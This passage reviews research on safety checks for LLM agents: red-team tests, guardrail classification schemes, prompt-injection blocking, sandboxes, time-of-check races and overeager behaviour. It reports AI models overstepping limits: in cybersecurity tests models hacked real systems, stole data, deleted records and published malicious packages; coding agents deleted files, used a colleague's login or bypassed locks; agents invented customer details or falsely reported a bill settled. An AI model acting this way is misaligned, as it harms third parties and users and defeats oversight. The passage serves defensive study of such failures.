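A bound on an agent's failure rate in deployment, such as the one the rule of three gives, requires a random sample of the requests users will send. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation was more limited.

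### What red-team tests can establish

In *red-team testing*, people or models try to make an agent misbehave. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and developers can rerun it after every change to check that their fix still works. A failed attack proves much less, because a later attacker may have more time, more skill or a better model.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh's tests of restricted tools are a small example. For each of 248 pairs of an agent and a tool it may not use, GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to five requests meant to tempt the agent into calling the tool. It succeeded for 23 pairs (9.3%). In one workflow, a request for recent viral posts led a social media agent to attempt a forbidden web search.

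For the other 225 pairs, five attempts by a small model are weak evidence that the restriction will hold. The count of 23 is also too low, because it leaves out attempts by agents other than the one under test. In an airline's customer-service workflow, a request aimed at the seat-booking agent led the reception agent to attempt a look-up it was not allowed to make, but the results list no violations for that workflow.

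Red-team tests can provide coverage-based assurance if the testers declare a list of attacks and report which ones they tried. They do not provide a statistical bound on future attacks, and neither does the bounty contest for the Open Agent Passport. Many developers do little security testing. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned security, performance, resilience or similar requirements.

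### What training changes

*Alignment training* adjusts a model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the outputs its developers want, such as a refusal when a user asks for help with fraud. This changes the scores used to calculate each token's probability. Unlike a mask, which can set a forbidden token's score to minus infinity, training changes scores only by finite amounts, so every token keeps a nonzero probability.

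Training can lower the share of an agent's actions that break a rule, but it cannot guarantee that any single action will comply. Software that always picks the most probable token would avoid the rare errors that come from sampling an improbable one. But the most probable token depends on the whole context, and nobody can test every context an agent might encounter.

The effect can still be large. In Anthropic's prompt-injection test, attacks on its latest models almost never succeeded, even without the auto mode classifier. But without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the shop's rules in most of the adversarial retail tasks used to test Agent-C.

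Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested how often trained agents refuse harmful tasks. Their benchmark, OASIS, has 375 harmful tasks and 60 harmless ones in a simulated environment with 53 tools. The harmful tasks vary in length and in how well they hide their purpose. The table gives the share of tasks that five of the models refused when they had to choose their own tools.

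| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 74.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 27.2% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.0% | 19.0% |

Ma and colleagues asked the models beforehand whether the harmful tasks could cause harm, and the models said yes more than 99% of the time, so an inability to recognise harm does not fully explain the failures. The models generally refused less often when a task's purpose was better disguised.

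The main difference between the two large Qwen models is that the "Thinking" version reasons at length before it answers. Yet it refused far fewer harmful tasks than the other. Ma and colleagues suggest that training for complex planning may have weakened the earlier safety training, but they did not test this explanation.

Most models refused more often when the researchers told them which tool to use at each step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate, for example, rose from 39% to 78%. Ma and colleagues think the effort of planning interferes with a model's judgement about safety. Alternatively, the list of tools may have made the task's purpose more obvious.

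Some models also appeared safer on longer tasks. The researchers attribute this to a lack of ability. An agent that cannot complete a harmful task may be classed with agents that refuse it, but it could become more dangerous as its planning improves, even if its refusal training stays the same.

Ma and colleagues also found that agents mostly decide whether to refuse at the start of a task and do not reassess it as they work. The models tested all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. For the payment assistant, an early decision would not be enough. A request to "answer today's email" is harmless when the user makes it, but the twelfth message might contain instructions to pay a stranger. To stop before paying, the model would have to reconsider the task after reading that message.

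## How do the published classifications differ, and which cases do they dispute?

Suppose a gate checks each of the assistant's payments just before the harness sends it. Rashidi would call this gate "pre-action". Dantas and colleagues would call it "runtime", because they reserve "pre-execution" for checks on a complete plan. Xiao, Wang and Sun (2026), in *S³*, instead use "pre-execution" for training and input filters that act before the agent starts a task. Many disagreements between the published classifications are only about terminology, but a few concern what a mechanism does.

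### Where the two axes come from

The timing axis resembles an old distinction in computer security. Preventive controls such as passwords stop an unwanted event, detective controls such as intrusion alarms detect it, and corrective controls such as backups repair the damage. Ng and colleagues recount that early security researchers often relied on trusted components being correct, until the Morris worm showed how badly this could fail on an open network. Practitioners then began to combine several layers of controls.

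Research on reinforcement learning drew a finer distinction among checks that run before an action. In 2018 Alshiekh and colleagues described *shields*, which use a formal rule to keep a learning agent from taking unsafe actions. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose, then replaces an unsafe choice before it is carried out. For language-model agents, a mask on token scores works like a preemptive shield, and a gate works like a post-posed one.

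The analogy has limits. A shield requires knowledge of which actions can lead to unsafe states. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that this knowledge is missing in the environments where language-model agents work. It is missing for many rules, but the gate can enforce a payment cap without it, just by adding up payments.

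The assurance axis closely resembles the three levels of safety that Brunke and colleagues distinguished in a 2022 review of robots that learn. At the lowest level, designers encourage a robot to respect a constraint, for example by penalising violations. At the middle level, the robot respects it with at least a stated probability, and at the highest, it is guaranteed to do so under stated assumptions. These levels roughly match no guarantee, a statistical guarantee and a deterministic guarantee. Coverage-based assurance has no counterpart among them because it comes from software testing.

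Most guardrails in use today would belong to the lowest level. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the layered defences that companies have adopted, from input filters to red-team testing, and finds that the evidence for them is mainly empirical. It looks to robotics for methods that could give firmer bounds.

### What each scheme sorts

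The schemes are hard to compare partly because they classify different things. *Designing Multi-layered Runtime Guardrails for Foundation Model Based Agents* (Shamsujjoha et al., 2024) draws on a systematic literature review to classify guardrails by the qualities they should have, the stage of the agent's pipeline where they work, and the *artefact* they inspect, such as a goal, a plan or a tool. Dantas et al. and Rashidi instead classify published studies, many of which propose no safety mechanism.

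| Scheme | What it sorts | Categories | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamsujjoha and colleagues | Runtime guardrails | Quality attributes; pipeline stages; artefacts | A separate dimension for strength of assurance |
| Ng and colleagues | Harness mechanisms | Preventive, detective, corrective, structural; separately, evidence that a task is finished | Training; tests before release |
| Dantas and colleagues | Studies of agents' plans | Specification, verification, enforcement; before execution, runtime, afterwards; formal grounding | Decoding as a separate moment; rollback |
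| Rashidi | Studies of execution security for coding agents | Before, at or after the action; mechanism or measurement | Training; strength of assurance |
| Uchibeke | Architectures for runtime safety | Authorisation, sandboxing, model screening | Decoding; repair after an action |
| Xiao and colleagues | Defences for agents | Before, during or after execution; several stages | Strength of assurance |
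| Bensalem and colleagues | Layers of checks outside the model | User, operational, functional | Training; deterministic guarantees for the whole system |

Some of these lists mix criteria. Ng and colleagues say they sort mechanisms by timing, but their "structural" category, which includes sandboxes and limits on permissions, describes how a mechanism is built. They also put escalation to a person under "corrective", although in their worked example a person approves risky commands before they run. Uchibeke's list combines timing and assurance. Authorisation and model screening both act before the action but differ in assurance, while sandboxing differs from both in timing.

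A single product can also fall into several categories. Xiao and colleagues classify Llama Guard, a classifier, as a pre-execution method, and Ng and colleagues classify it as a detective one, while Ray used it to judge tool calls. All three uses are possible because the developer decides at what point a classifier runs. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) avoids this problem by classifying decisions instead of the software that makes them. The four decisions are whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence for an answer, and whether to release the answer. The scheme covers only single exchanges with small language models, so it has no category for an action such as a payment.

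Bensalem and colleagues order checks by when the necessary facts become available. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three residents and bring water if needed:

- The *user layer* compares the plan with the request and the rules, for example to make sure that the robot does not disturb anyone during rest periods. It needs no observation of the world.
- The *operational layer* checks current conditions. It blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there.
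- The *functional layer* controls the movement itself, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm as it hands over a glass.

Each layer's guarantee is an assumption of the next, and all the guarantees are probabilistic. If the layers succeed with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that all three succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

however their failures depend on one another. With 99%, 98% and 97%, for example, the lower bound is 94%.

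Bensalem and colleagues conclude that no single layer can make an agent safe. One could object that a single program can run a new check whenever new facts arrive, but they reply that such a program has rebuilt the three stages inside one component. If so, they have shown that some checks have to come late, but not that an agent needs three separate guardrails.

The ordering is still useful for the payment assistant. Software can check a recipient against the approved list as soon as the model has written the address, but it cannot tell whether the revocation rule is met until the moment of sending, because the user may revoke access at any time. The functional layer has no obvious counterpart in an assistant that only sends email and makes payments.

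### What the counts show

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and classified 15 as acting before execution, 8 at runtime and 6 afterwards, with no defined moment for the other 9. Some of the studies counted are not safety mechanisms for agents. Five of the 15 translate written requirements into logic and never check an agent, and four of the six post-hoc studies are benchmarks. Without these, the counts are 10 before execution, 8 at runtime and 2 afterwards.

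The review's sample is also uncertain. Three members of the review team later screened the results of a repeated search. They found 11 eligible studies that the review had missed, and judged that three included studies, all translation tools in the "before execution" group, were out of scope. The missed studies include at least two runtime-verification systems. Pre-execution work could therefore have a smaller lead than in the published figures.

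Rashidi reviewed 39 papers and counted 17 that propose mechanisms. Eight of these mechanisms act before the agent's action, eight at the time of the action and only one after it. Another 17 papers measure risks or test existing defences, and the remaining five provide background or a general perspective.

Rashidi's count of one post-action paper is unreliable because Rashidi assigned a stage to each topic, not to each paper. The one paper counted is about Agent-Sentry, which blocks actions before they run. DeltaBox and Yan's sandbox can both restore an earlier state after an action, but they count as "at-action" because their topic is isolation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also proposes snapshots for correcting an agent's changes, but it counts as a measurement because its topic is the weakness of existing policies. Sorting paper by paper would give at least three post-action mechanisms,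 and Agent-Sentry would not be among them.

Counting the paper on file snapshots as a mechanism would raise the total from 17 to at least 18, so three would still be a small share. The survey *Always-On Agents* also found few works that describe rollback.

Ng and colleagues examined a much larger sample, the titles of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025. They estimate that 58–64% of the alignment papers concerned training and only 5–8% concerned mechanisms in the harness. By contrast, only two studies in Dantas and colleagues' sample propose safety training. Much of this difference comes from where each group searched. Dantas and colleagues looked for work on formal verification, while Ng and colleagues note that harness mechanisms often appear in product documentation and technical reports instead of conference papers. None of these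 counts measures how often developers use each kind of mechanism.

### Agent-C: decoding or a gate?

Dantas and colleagues classify Agent-C as runtime monitoring, alongside AgentSpec, which checks finished calls. Bensalem and colleagues describe it as enforcing rules during generation. Each description is partly right. When Agent-C has access to token scores, it enforces the grammar and argument types while the model writes, as a preemptive shield would. But its solver needs a complete call, so it checks the rules about the order of actions after the call is written, more like a post-posed shield. With a closed model, Agent-C is only a gate that blocks calls that break the rules and prompts the model to try again.

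For safety, the choice of label makes little difference, since both versions kept the agent within the rules in every test.

Bensalem and colleagues place Agent-C in the user layer, whose checks need no observation of the world. But before an agent may open Sofia Li's order, Agent-C has to check who owns it, using information that a tool returns during the task. By their own criterion, at least part of this check belongs in the operational layer.

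### Agent-Sentry: a record of the past that stops the next action

Rashidi classifies Agent-Sentry as "execution provenance", a category for systems that record what an agent did so that someone can judge it afterwards. Yet Rashidi also reports that it stops 94.3% of successful prompt injections. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal et al., 2026) describes a system that learns from records of earlier runs and examines each action before the agent takes it.

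Suppose a user writes "pay the bill in bills.txt", and the file contains an account number that the agent has never used. Agent-Sentry handles the transfer as follows:

1. It records where each argument came from, such as the user's request, a trusted tool or untrusted text. Here the account number comes from an untrusted file.
2. A classifier trained on earlier runs estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It uses the order of the tool calls and the sources of the arguments, and it does not interpret the file's text. A probability below 0.33 allows the call, and one of 0.66 or more blocks it. This call falls in between.
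3. The system looks up the account number in a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. The number is new and its source is untrusted, so the list cannot clear it.
4. A language model compares the call with the user's request and an excerpt from the file. It should allow the payment if the number is part of an ordinary bill, and block it if the number comes from an inserted instruction such as "use this account instead".

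Sequeira and colleagues tested the system on 5,380 recorded runs of seven agents. It blocked 96.8% of the attacks and let 96.4% of the legitimate runs finish. The classifier decided 96.1% of the actions by itself, and only 3.1% reached the language model. With hand-designed patterns instead of the trained classifier, the system blocked 95.3% of the attacks but let only 89.3% of the legitimate runs finish, and the language model had to decide 31% of the actions.

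Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs on the original tasks of AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. All these tests replayed recorded runs, so they do not show what an agent would try after a block. In Ray's experiments, an agent's reaction to a block sometimes led it into an attack it would otherwise have missed.

Agent-Sentry acts before an action and offers no guarantee. Its thresholds divide the range from 0 to 1 into three equal parts and were not calibrated on known violations. The list gives repeatable answers, but it can only allow a call or pass it on. Sequeira and colleagues call the language model's test a heuristic and expect it to miss a forged invoice that looks genuine apart from the account number.

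### Sandboxes: which action do they precede?

Uchibeke classifies a sandbox as "during action", Rashidi as "at-action", and Ng and colleagues as structural. An engineer sets the sandbox's limits before the run, and the operating system enforces them while the program runs.

Whether the sandbox acts before or during the action depends on what counts as the action. It acts during the tool call that starts `python3 setup.py`, but before the script connects to the bank, because it refuses the connection before any data leaves. The connection is the better unit for preventing harm, since starting the script moves no money.

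The word "sandbox" also covers mechanisms that act at different times. Yan's system blocks a list of destructive commands before they run and restores the folder after other commands fail. Classifying the whole system under a single time would leave out either the blocking or the restoring.

Uchibeke also states in the comparison that sandboxes provide no defence against prompt injection. Yet ceLLMate, one of the sandboxes given as examples there, stopped every simulated injection in a test that Uchibeke cites elsewhere in the paper. A sandbox cannot keep planted text from misleading the model, but it can stop the resulting action if that action needs a file or connection outside the sandbox's limits.

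### Self-critique: advice or a check?

In *self-critique*, a model reviews and revises its own output. Dantas and colleagues classify Self-Refine, a 2023 self-critique method, as post-hoc, which they define as analysis of a finished run that cannot prevent harm during the run. This classification is right if the payment assistant reviews its work at the end of the day, but wrong if it reviews a draft transfer before the harness runs it, since a correction at that point prevents the payment. A model can also reconsider within its own reasoning before it writes the call, which makes the review part of generating the output.

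It matters more whether the harness waits for the review and refuses a call that fails it. If it does, self-critique is a gate with a model as its judge; otherwise, it is only advice. Dantas and colleagues make this distinction themselves when they separate verification, which reports a violation, from enforcement, which intervenes.

Self-critique provides no guarantee unless engineers calibrate the reviewer, and the reviewer is likely to share the agent's mistakes. If a planted email has convinced the model that Mallory is the new landlord, the same model may well believe it again during the review. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises developers not to use a model to guard itself, and counts even a model with extra safety training as a single layer of protection. Bensalem and colleagues think using different models would help only partly, since leading models share much of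 their training data.

### Which distinctions survive

Much of the dispute disappears if a classification separately records when a mechanism is prepared, when its check runs, and what it can still prevent at that point.

| Mechanism | Preparation | When the check runs | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C with token scores | Developers write rules before deployment | While the model writes a call and once the call is complete | The call |
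| VeriGuard | Software proves the policy code before the run | Before each action | The action |
| Agent-Sentry | Developers train it on earlier runs | Before each action | The action |
| Sandbox | An engineer sets limits before the run | When a program requests a file or connection | That request, but not earlier ones |
| Rollback | The harness saves a snapshot before the action | After the action | Lasting damage to what the snapshot covers |
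| Self-critique of a draft call | A developer writes the review prompt | Before the call runs | The call, if the harness waits |

VeriGuard shows why the table needs separate columns for when a mechanism is verified and when it acts. Dantas and colleagues list it as a pre-execution study because it proves its code correct in advance, but that code then checks the agent's actions one at a time. Similarly, a calibrated judge is calibrated in advance and then checks actions one at a time.

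The most important distinction in timing is whether a check runs before an effect commits, because this determines whether it can prevent harm or only help repair it. The distinction between decoding and a gate is useful to engineers because it affects cost and task success, but it has little effect on how strong a guarantee can be. Rashidi's separation of mechanisms from measurements is also sound, and would have kept the benchmarks out of Dantas and colleagues' post-hoc group. The categories "structural" and "runtime" are less useful because each covers mechanisms that act at different times.

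The two axes are correlated in the published work. In the classification by Dantas and colleagues, all 15 pre-execution studies have a formal basis, such as temporal logic or theorem proving. Six of the 8 runtime studies and 1 of the 6 post-execution studies have a formal basis that does not rely on heuristics. This is probably because a proof requires a definite object, such as a workflow graph or a gate's code, and these exist before the agent runs. A formal basis is not the same as a guarantee. For example, ProbGuard counts as probabilistic, although its experiments used too few runs for its error bound to apply.

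Still, neither axis determines the other. Before an action, the payment cap's gate gives a deterministic guarantee, a calibrated judge gives a statistical one, and Agent-Sentry gives none. After an action, a complete snapshot can guarantee that files return to their earlier state, while a model that reads the trace guarantees nothing. Before deployment, an exhaustive search of a workflow gives a guarantee, but safety training does not. Coverage-based assurance is the exception, because it comes from tests that engineers usually run before deployment, even when the tested mechanism acts later.

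The timing of a check limits what it can guarantee. A check that runs after a transfer cannot guarantee that the assistant stays within its payment cap, however reliable the check is. On its own, it can guarantee at most something the harness controls, such as blocking all further transfers.

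## Why can a system with a sound check still cause harm or fail its task?

The gate that enforces the payment cap is sound only if every payment passes through it, the facts it relies on are still true when the money moves, and the rule matches what the user wants. Each of these assumptions has failed in tests or in real systems. Even when all of them hold, an agent can obey every rule and still fail to finish its task.

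### Actions that bypass the check

In November 2026, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can turn into actions, and eight arrangements of checks, including one with no check. They then worked out which paths each arrangement covers. The counts below leave out paths where coverage depends on how a company sets up its system.

| Where the check sits | Paths covered, out of 15 | What the check can read |
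|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | Nothing |
| A gateway between the harness and its tools (three versions) | 1 to 3 | The full text of each request |
| Inside the harness (three versions) | 5 | Mainly the tool's name, its arguments and the session |
| The kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 | File names and network addresses |

Five paths bypass every check outside the kernel, including those inside the harness and at a gateway. Adding a gateway to the harness checks therefore does not block any of these paths.

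A kernel check covers most paths but reveals little about what an action means. It can record that a program contacted the bank, but not how much money the program sent or which user request led to the payment. It also records activity from programs that have nothing to do with the agent.

Most of these counts come from analysis, not measurement. The tests replayed 15 fixed actions that used only four of the paths, while a separate sensor recorded what happened. With a gateway and harness checks, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions took effect without a check. ActPlane, a control that works in the kernel, missed all seven tool calls and one other action, so it covered much less than a control in the kernel could. Only one of the 15 actions escaped both setups, so they complement each other.

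These figures measure only whether an action reaches a check. The check may still make the wrong decision.

### Containment that was not in place

A sandbox can block paths that a gate does not cover, but only if someone has configured it correctly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

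In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target, and the prompt didn't state which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name resembled its target's. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise included it, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised its environment was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

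Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents as it learned more. It first disclosed three of them in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and described them as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

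The models also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products. Later tests showed that one set of these safeguards would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and that the classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the reasoning's description of the environment as a simulation.

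In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident that correct isolation would not have prevented. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Engineers can test containment before they rely on it. Before each guardscope run, the software attempts an action that the policy must refuse, and the run starts only if the refusal appears in the records. A similar attempt to reach the internet would probably have exposed the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests.

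### Facts that change between the check and the action

A check can be correct when it runs and out of date when the action takes effect. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* (TOCTOU) race. If P(*u*, *s*) means that action *u* is safe in state *s*, the danger is that

P(*u*, state at the check) is true, but P(*u*, state at the action) is false.

Agents are prone to such races because a model may take several seconds to choose its next step. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents for this problem. In one case, the user wants a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The page shows $500 when the agent reads it, but the price rises to $700 before the agent clicks "buy". All ten agents tested failed on at least one type of page change. Checking the page again just before the click reduced the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth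 of a second, but did not eliminate it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 AgentDojo tasks that require at least two tool calls. By their own reading, 56 of these tasks could go wrong if data changed between one call and the next. They tried three defences on an agent running on GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
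- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected only 14% of those in the agent's plans.
- Merging two calls into one reduced the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Together, the defences reduced the share of executed traces with such a flaw from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The 12% is surprisingly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. It may include only the flaws that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. Merging the calls shortened the gap by 95%, which makes a race less likely but still possible.

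To rule out the race, the system that carries out the action must check the conditions in the same indivisible, or *atomic*, step. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a database by forcing another program to make its change at the worst moment. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of attempts ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. With atomic checks, none did in 3,520 attempts per method.

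The atomic checks differed in how often they blocked write attempts after harmless changes. One blocked a write if anything in the database had changed, so it blocked all of these attempts. Another blocked a write only if the record in question had a new version number, and it blocked 80% of them. A third tested the conditions that made the action safe and blocked none.

The version check also has to use the version number that the harness recorded. When it used the number in the model's request, 4.9% of attempts led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had read.

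Approvals can also go out of date. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for since-fixed flaws in three agent products. In five of them, the approval remained valid after a fact it relied on had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. In the other 12, the approval did not cover the action the agent carried out.

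An approval that nobody has revoked can still be out of date. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) shows this in a live run with three sessions. The first session read a file and requested approval to change it. While it waited, the second session saved a newer version. The first then received approval while the third was reading the file, and overwrote the newer version. The software had rechecked who was acting, where and with what permission, but not whether the file had changed.

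Checking each fact separately can fail too, even if every fact is current. Suppose the user approves Dana's invoice for $200. Dana replaces it with one for $300, and the user approves that too, then withdraws the second approval. A gate might check that some approval is still active and that some approval matches the current invoice. Both checks pass, but no active approval covers the $300 invoice. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval to meet all the conditions at the moment the action takes effect.

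In tests with the agent framework LangChain, this method stopped 28 unauthorised writes that the framework's own approval process let through. It typically added less than a millisecond per action. Like other gates, it works only if every protected action passes through it and the policy lists every relevant fact.

### Rules that miss what people meant

Zheng and colleagues also tested five hazards that their declared safety conditions did not mention. The check that had otherwise performed best enforced those conditions correctly, but it let all five hazards through because the conditions were incomplete.

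The payment cap could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer stores the running totals by account number, and Dana has two accounts. The assistant could then pay Dana $1,000 in a day under a $500 cap. A proof that no account receives more than $500 a day would still be valid, but the user wanted a limit for each person.

A language model that writes the formal rule can make mistakes that are hard to spot. The low translation scores that Dantas and colleagues cite come from Planetarium, a benchmark of planning problems. GPT-4o's translations were well formed 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best model trained for this task reached 34.2%. Planetarium checked the meaning by comparing each translation with a correct one.

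A syntax check would therefore have accepted almost all of GPT-4o's translations, even though about three quarters of them were wrong. If engineers prove that an agent follows a mistranslated rule, the proof gives false confidence. These percentages may not apply to safety policies or newer models, since Planetarium tests planning problems and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But newer models' translations also need to be tested for correct meaning, because well-formed output is weak evidence that the meaning is right.

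People also write incomplete rules. According to Rashidi, most deployed lists of forbidden commands proved fragile when researchers tested them. Rashidi also found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy.

### Permitted actions that nobody asked for

Suppose a user asks the assistant why Dana's invoice is still unpaid, and the assistant pays it. The gate allows the payment because it is within the cap, but the user only asked a question. Researchers call this *scope creep* or *overeager* behaviour, where an agent does more than the user authorised while trying to help.

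Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, measured overeager behaviour on ordinary tasks with no attacker. In one task, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish, project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of some passwords. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted everything.

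The researchers switched off Claude Code's permission gate and gave it two versions of each of 76 such tasks, identical except that one included a statement of what the user had authorised. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent went beyond its authority.

| Model running in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
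| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A test that states the scope can therefore make an agent seem more careful than it would be with real users, who rarely list everything that is off limits. The size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose these tasks by hand, and the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in a larger set that also randomly varied the wording, files and other details.

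The harness made a larger difference than the model. On 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness that asks before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks on average, so asking first had no obvious drawback. The 27.7% and 1.1% figures are probably somewhat too high, because a person who reviewed a sample of the runs flagged by the automatic rules found that about a quarter were acceptable.

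Newer models still overreach, but the rate depends heavily on the situation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through and had another model continue as the user. They tested Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro in three situations:

- The user asks only "how" and "why" questions, as in the invoice example.
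- The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to edit a file that is locked.

The models' average scores for how far they exceeded their instructions ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10. But the behaviour each situation was designed to elicit occurred in 1% to 94% of runs. The models used a colleague's login details in only 1% to 6% of runs.

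When the project's instructions said not to bypass file locks, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing them entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued. A gate could enforce this rule whatever the model does, but only if someone thinks of it in advance.

Harmful actions that use the same tools as ordinary work are even harder to block. *EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against users who ask an agent to do something harmful. These requests succeeded 50.9% of the time without a defence and 44.3% with CaMeL. CaMeL did not help in telecom tasks, where the harmful actions used ordinary customer-service tools. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to stop instructions planted in data, but in these tests the harmful instructions came from the user.

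A series of permitted steps can also cause harm. For example, a trader can buy and sell the same shares to fake demand without making any single trade that looks wrong. To catch this, a gate would need the history of trades and a rule about their combined effect. Li and colleagues' system has a language model write such rules and code for each agent and type of work, then revise them after tests. The resulting harnesses reduced the success rate of harmful requests to 12.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.1% to 79.8%.

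### Safe actions that do not finish the task

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay Dana's $200 bill and confirm by email, but only $50 remains under the cap. The gate blocks the $200 payment, and the assistant then pays $50 and tells Dana that the bill is settled. Neither action breaks any of the three rules, but the assistant has not done what the user asked and has misled Dana.

A check can block most violations and still leave a low safe success rate, because that rate counts only tasks the agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues highlight a result in which a check stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely and correctly in most settings. They call this the *verifier tax*. The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), uses the term more narrowly for the extra computing and conversation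 the check requires.

Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 episodes on τ-bench, the set of customer-service tasks that Kamath and colleagues used to test Agent-C. They tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in three designs. The first let the model call tools directly. The second had the same model plan each step, propose an action and then review it as a verifier. The third also gave the verifier the shop's or airline's rules.

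When the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it, with up to three attempts per turn. If the verifier rejected all three, the harness carried out the last one anyway, so the gate would not have been sound even if the verifier had made no mistakes. This mattered little in practice because it happened in only 28 episodes.

The table compares the first design with the third. "Success" includes tasks that an agent completed by breaking a rule.

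| Model and domain | Success, no verifier | Success, verifier with rules | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier did not cause the low safe success rates, which were as low or lower without it. The agents failed most tasks in every design, and most of their successes broke a rule. The verifier clearly increased token use in the two designs that had it, to between 2.0 and 2.8 times that of the first design.

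The 94% is a share of proposed actions in a single setting, GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. One violation that gets through is enough to make a whole episode unsafe. The figure also probably doesn't include every kind of violation, because the verifier was a language model that had trouble recognising invented customer details.

Invented details were the most common violation in retail. In one episode without a verifier, a customer asked to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal information. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, got access to an account and completed the task. Sah and colleagues suggest a check that accepts a customer or order number only if it appeared in an earlier tool result. Ordinary software could enforce this rule exactly, but if an invented name happened to match an account, the lookup would return a real customer number and the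 check would accept it.

The study also reports low rates of recovery after a block, but these reflect the agents' overall performance more than the effect of blocking. Agents completed 18.7% of tasks in which the verifier had rejected at least one action and no tool had returned an error, compared with 21.3% of tasks with neither problem. The rate fell to 7.7% when both occurred. The study tested only two small models, and Dantas and colleagues say that its main finding needs independent replication.

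Agent-C raised the safe success rate on the same benchmark, even with a model of only 8 billion parameters. One likely reason is that its solver, unlike the verifier, never lets a forbidden call through. The two studies also define violations differently. Sah and colleagues count an invented name as a violation, while Agent-C's authentication rule requires only that an earlier look-up returned the owner of the order. Their safe success rates are therefore not directly comparable, but together they show that the effect of enforcement on task success varies.

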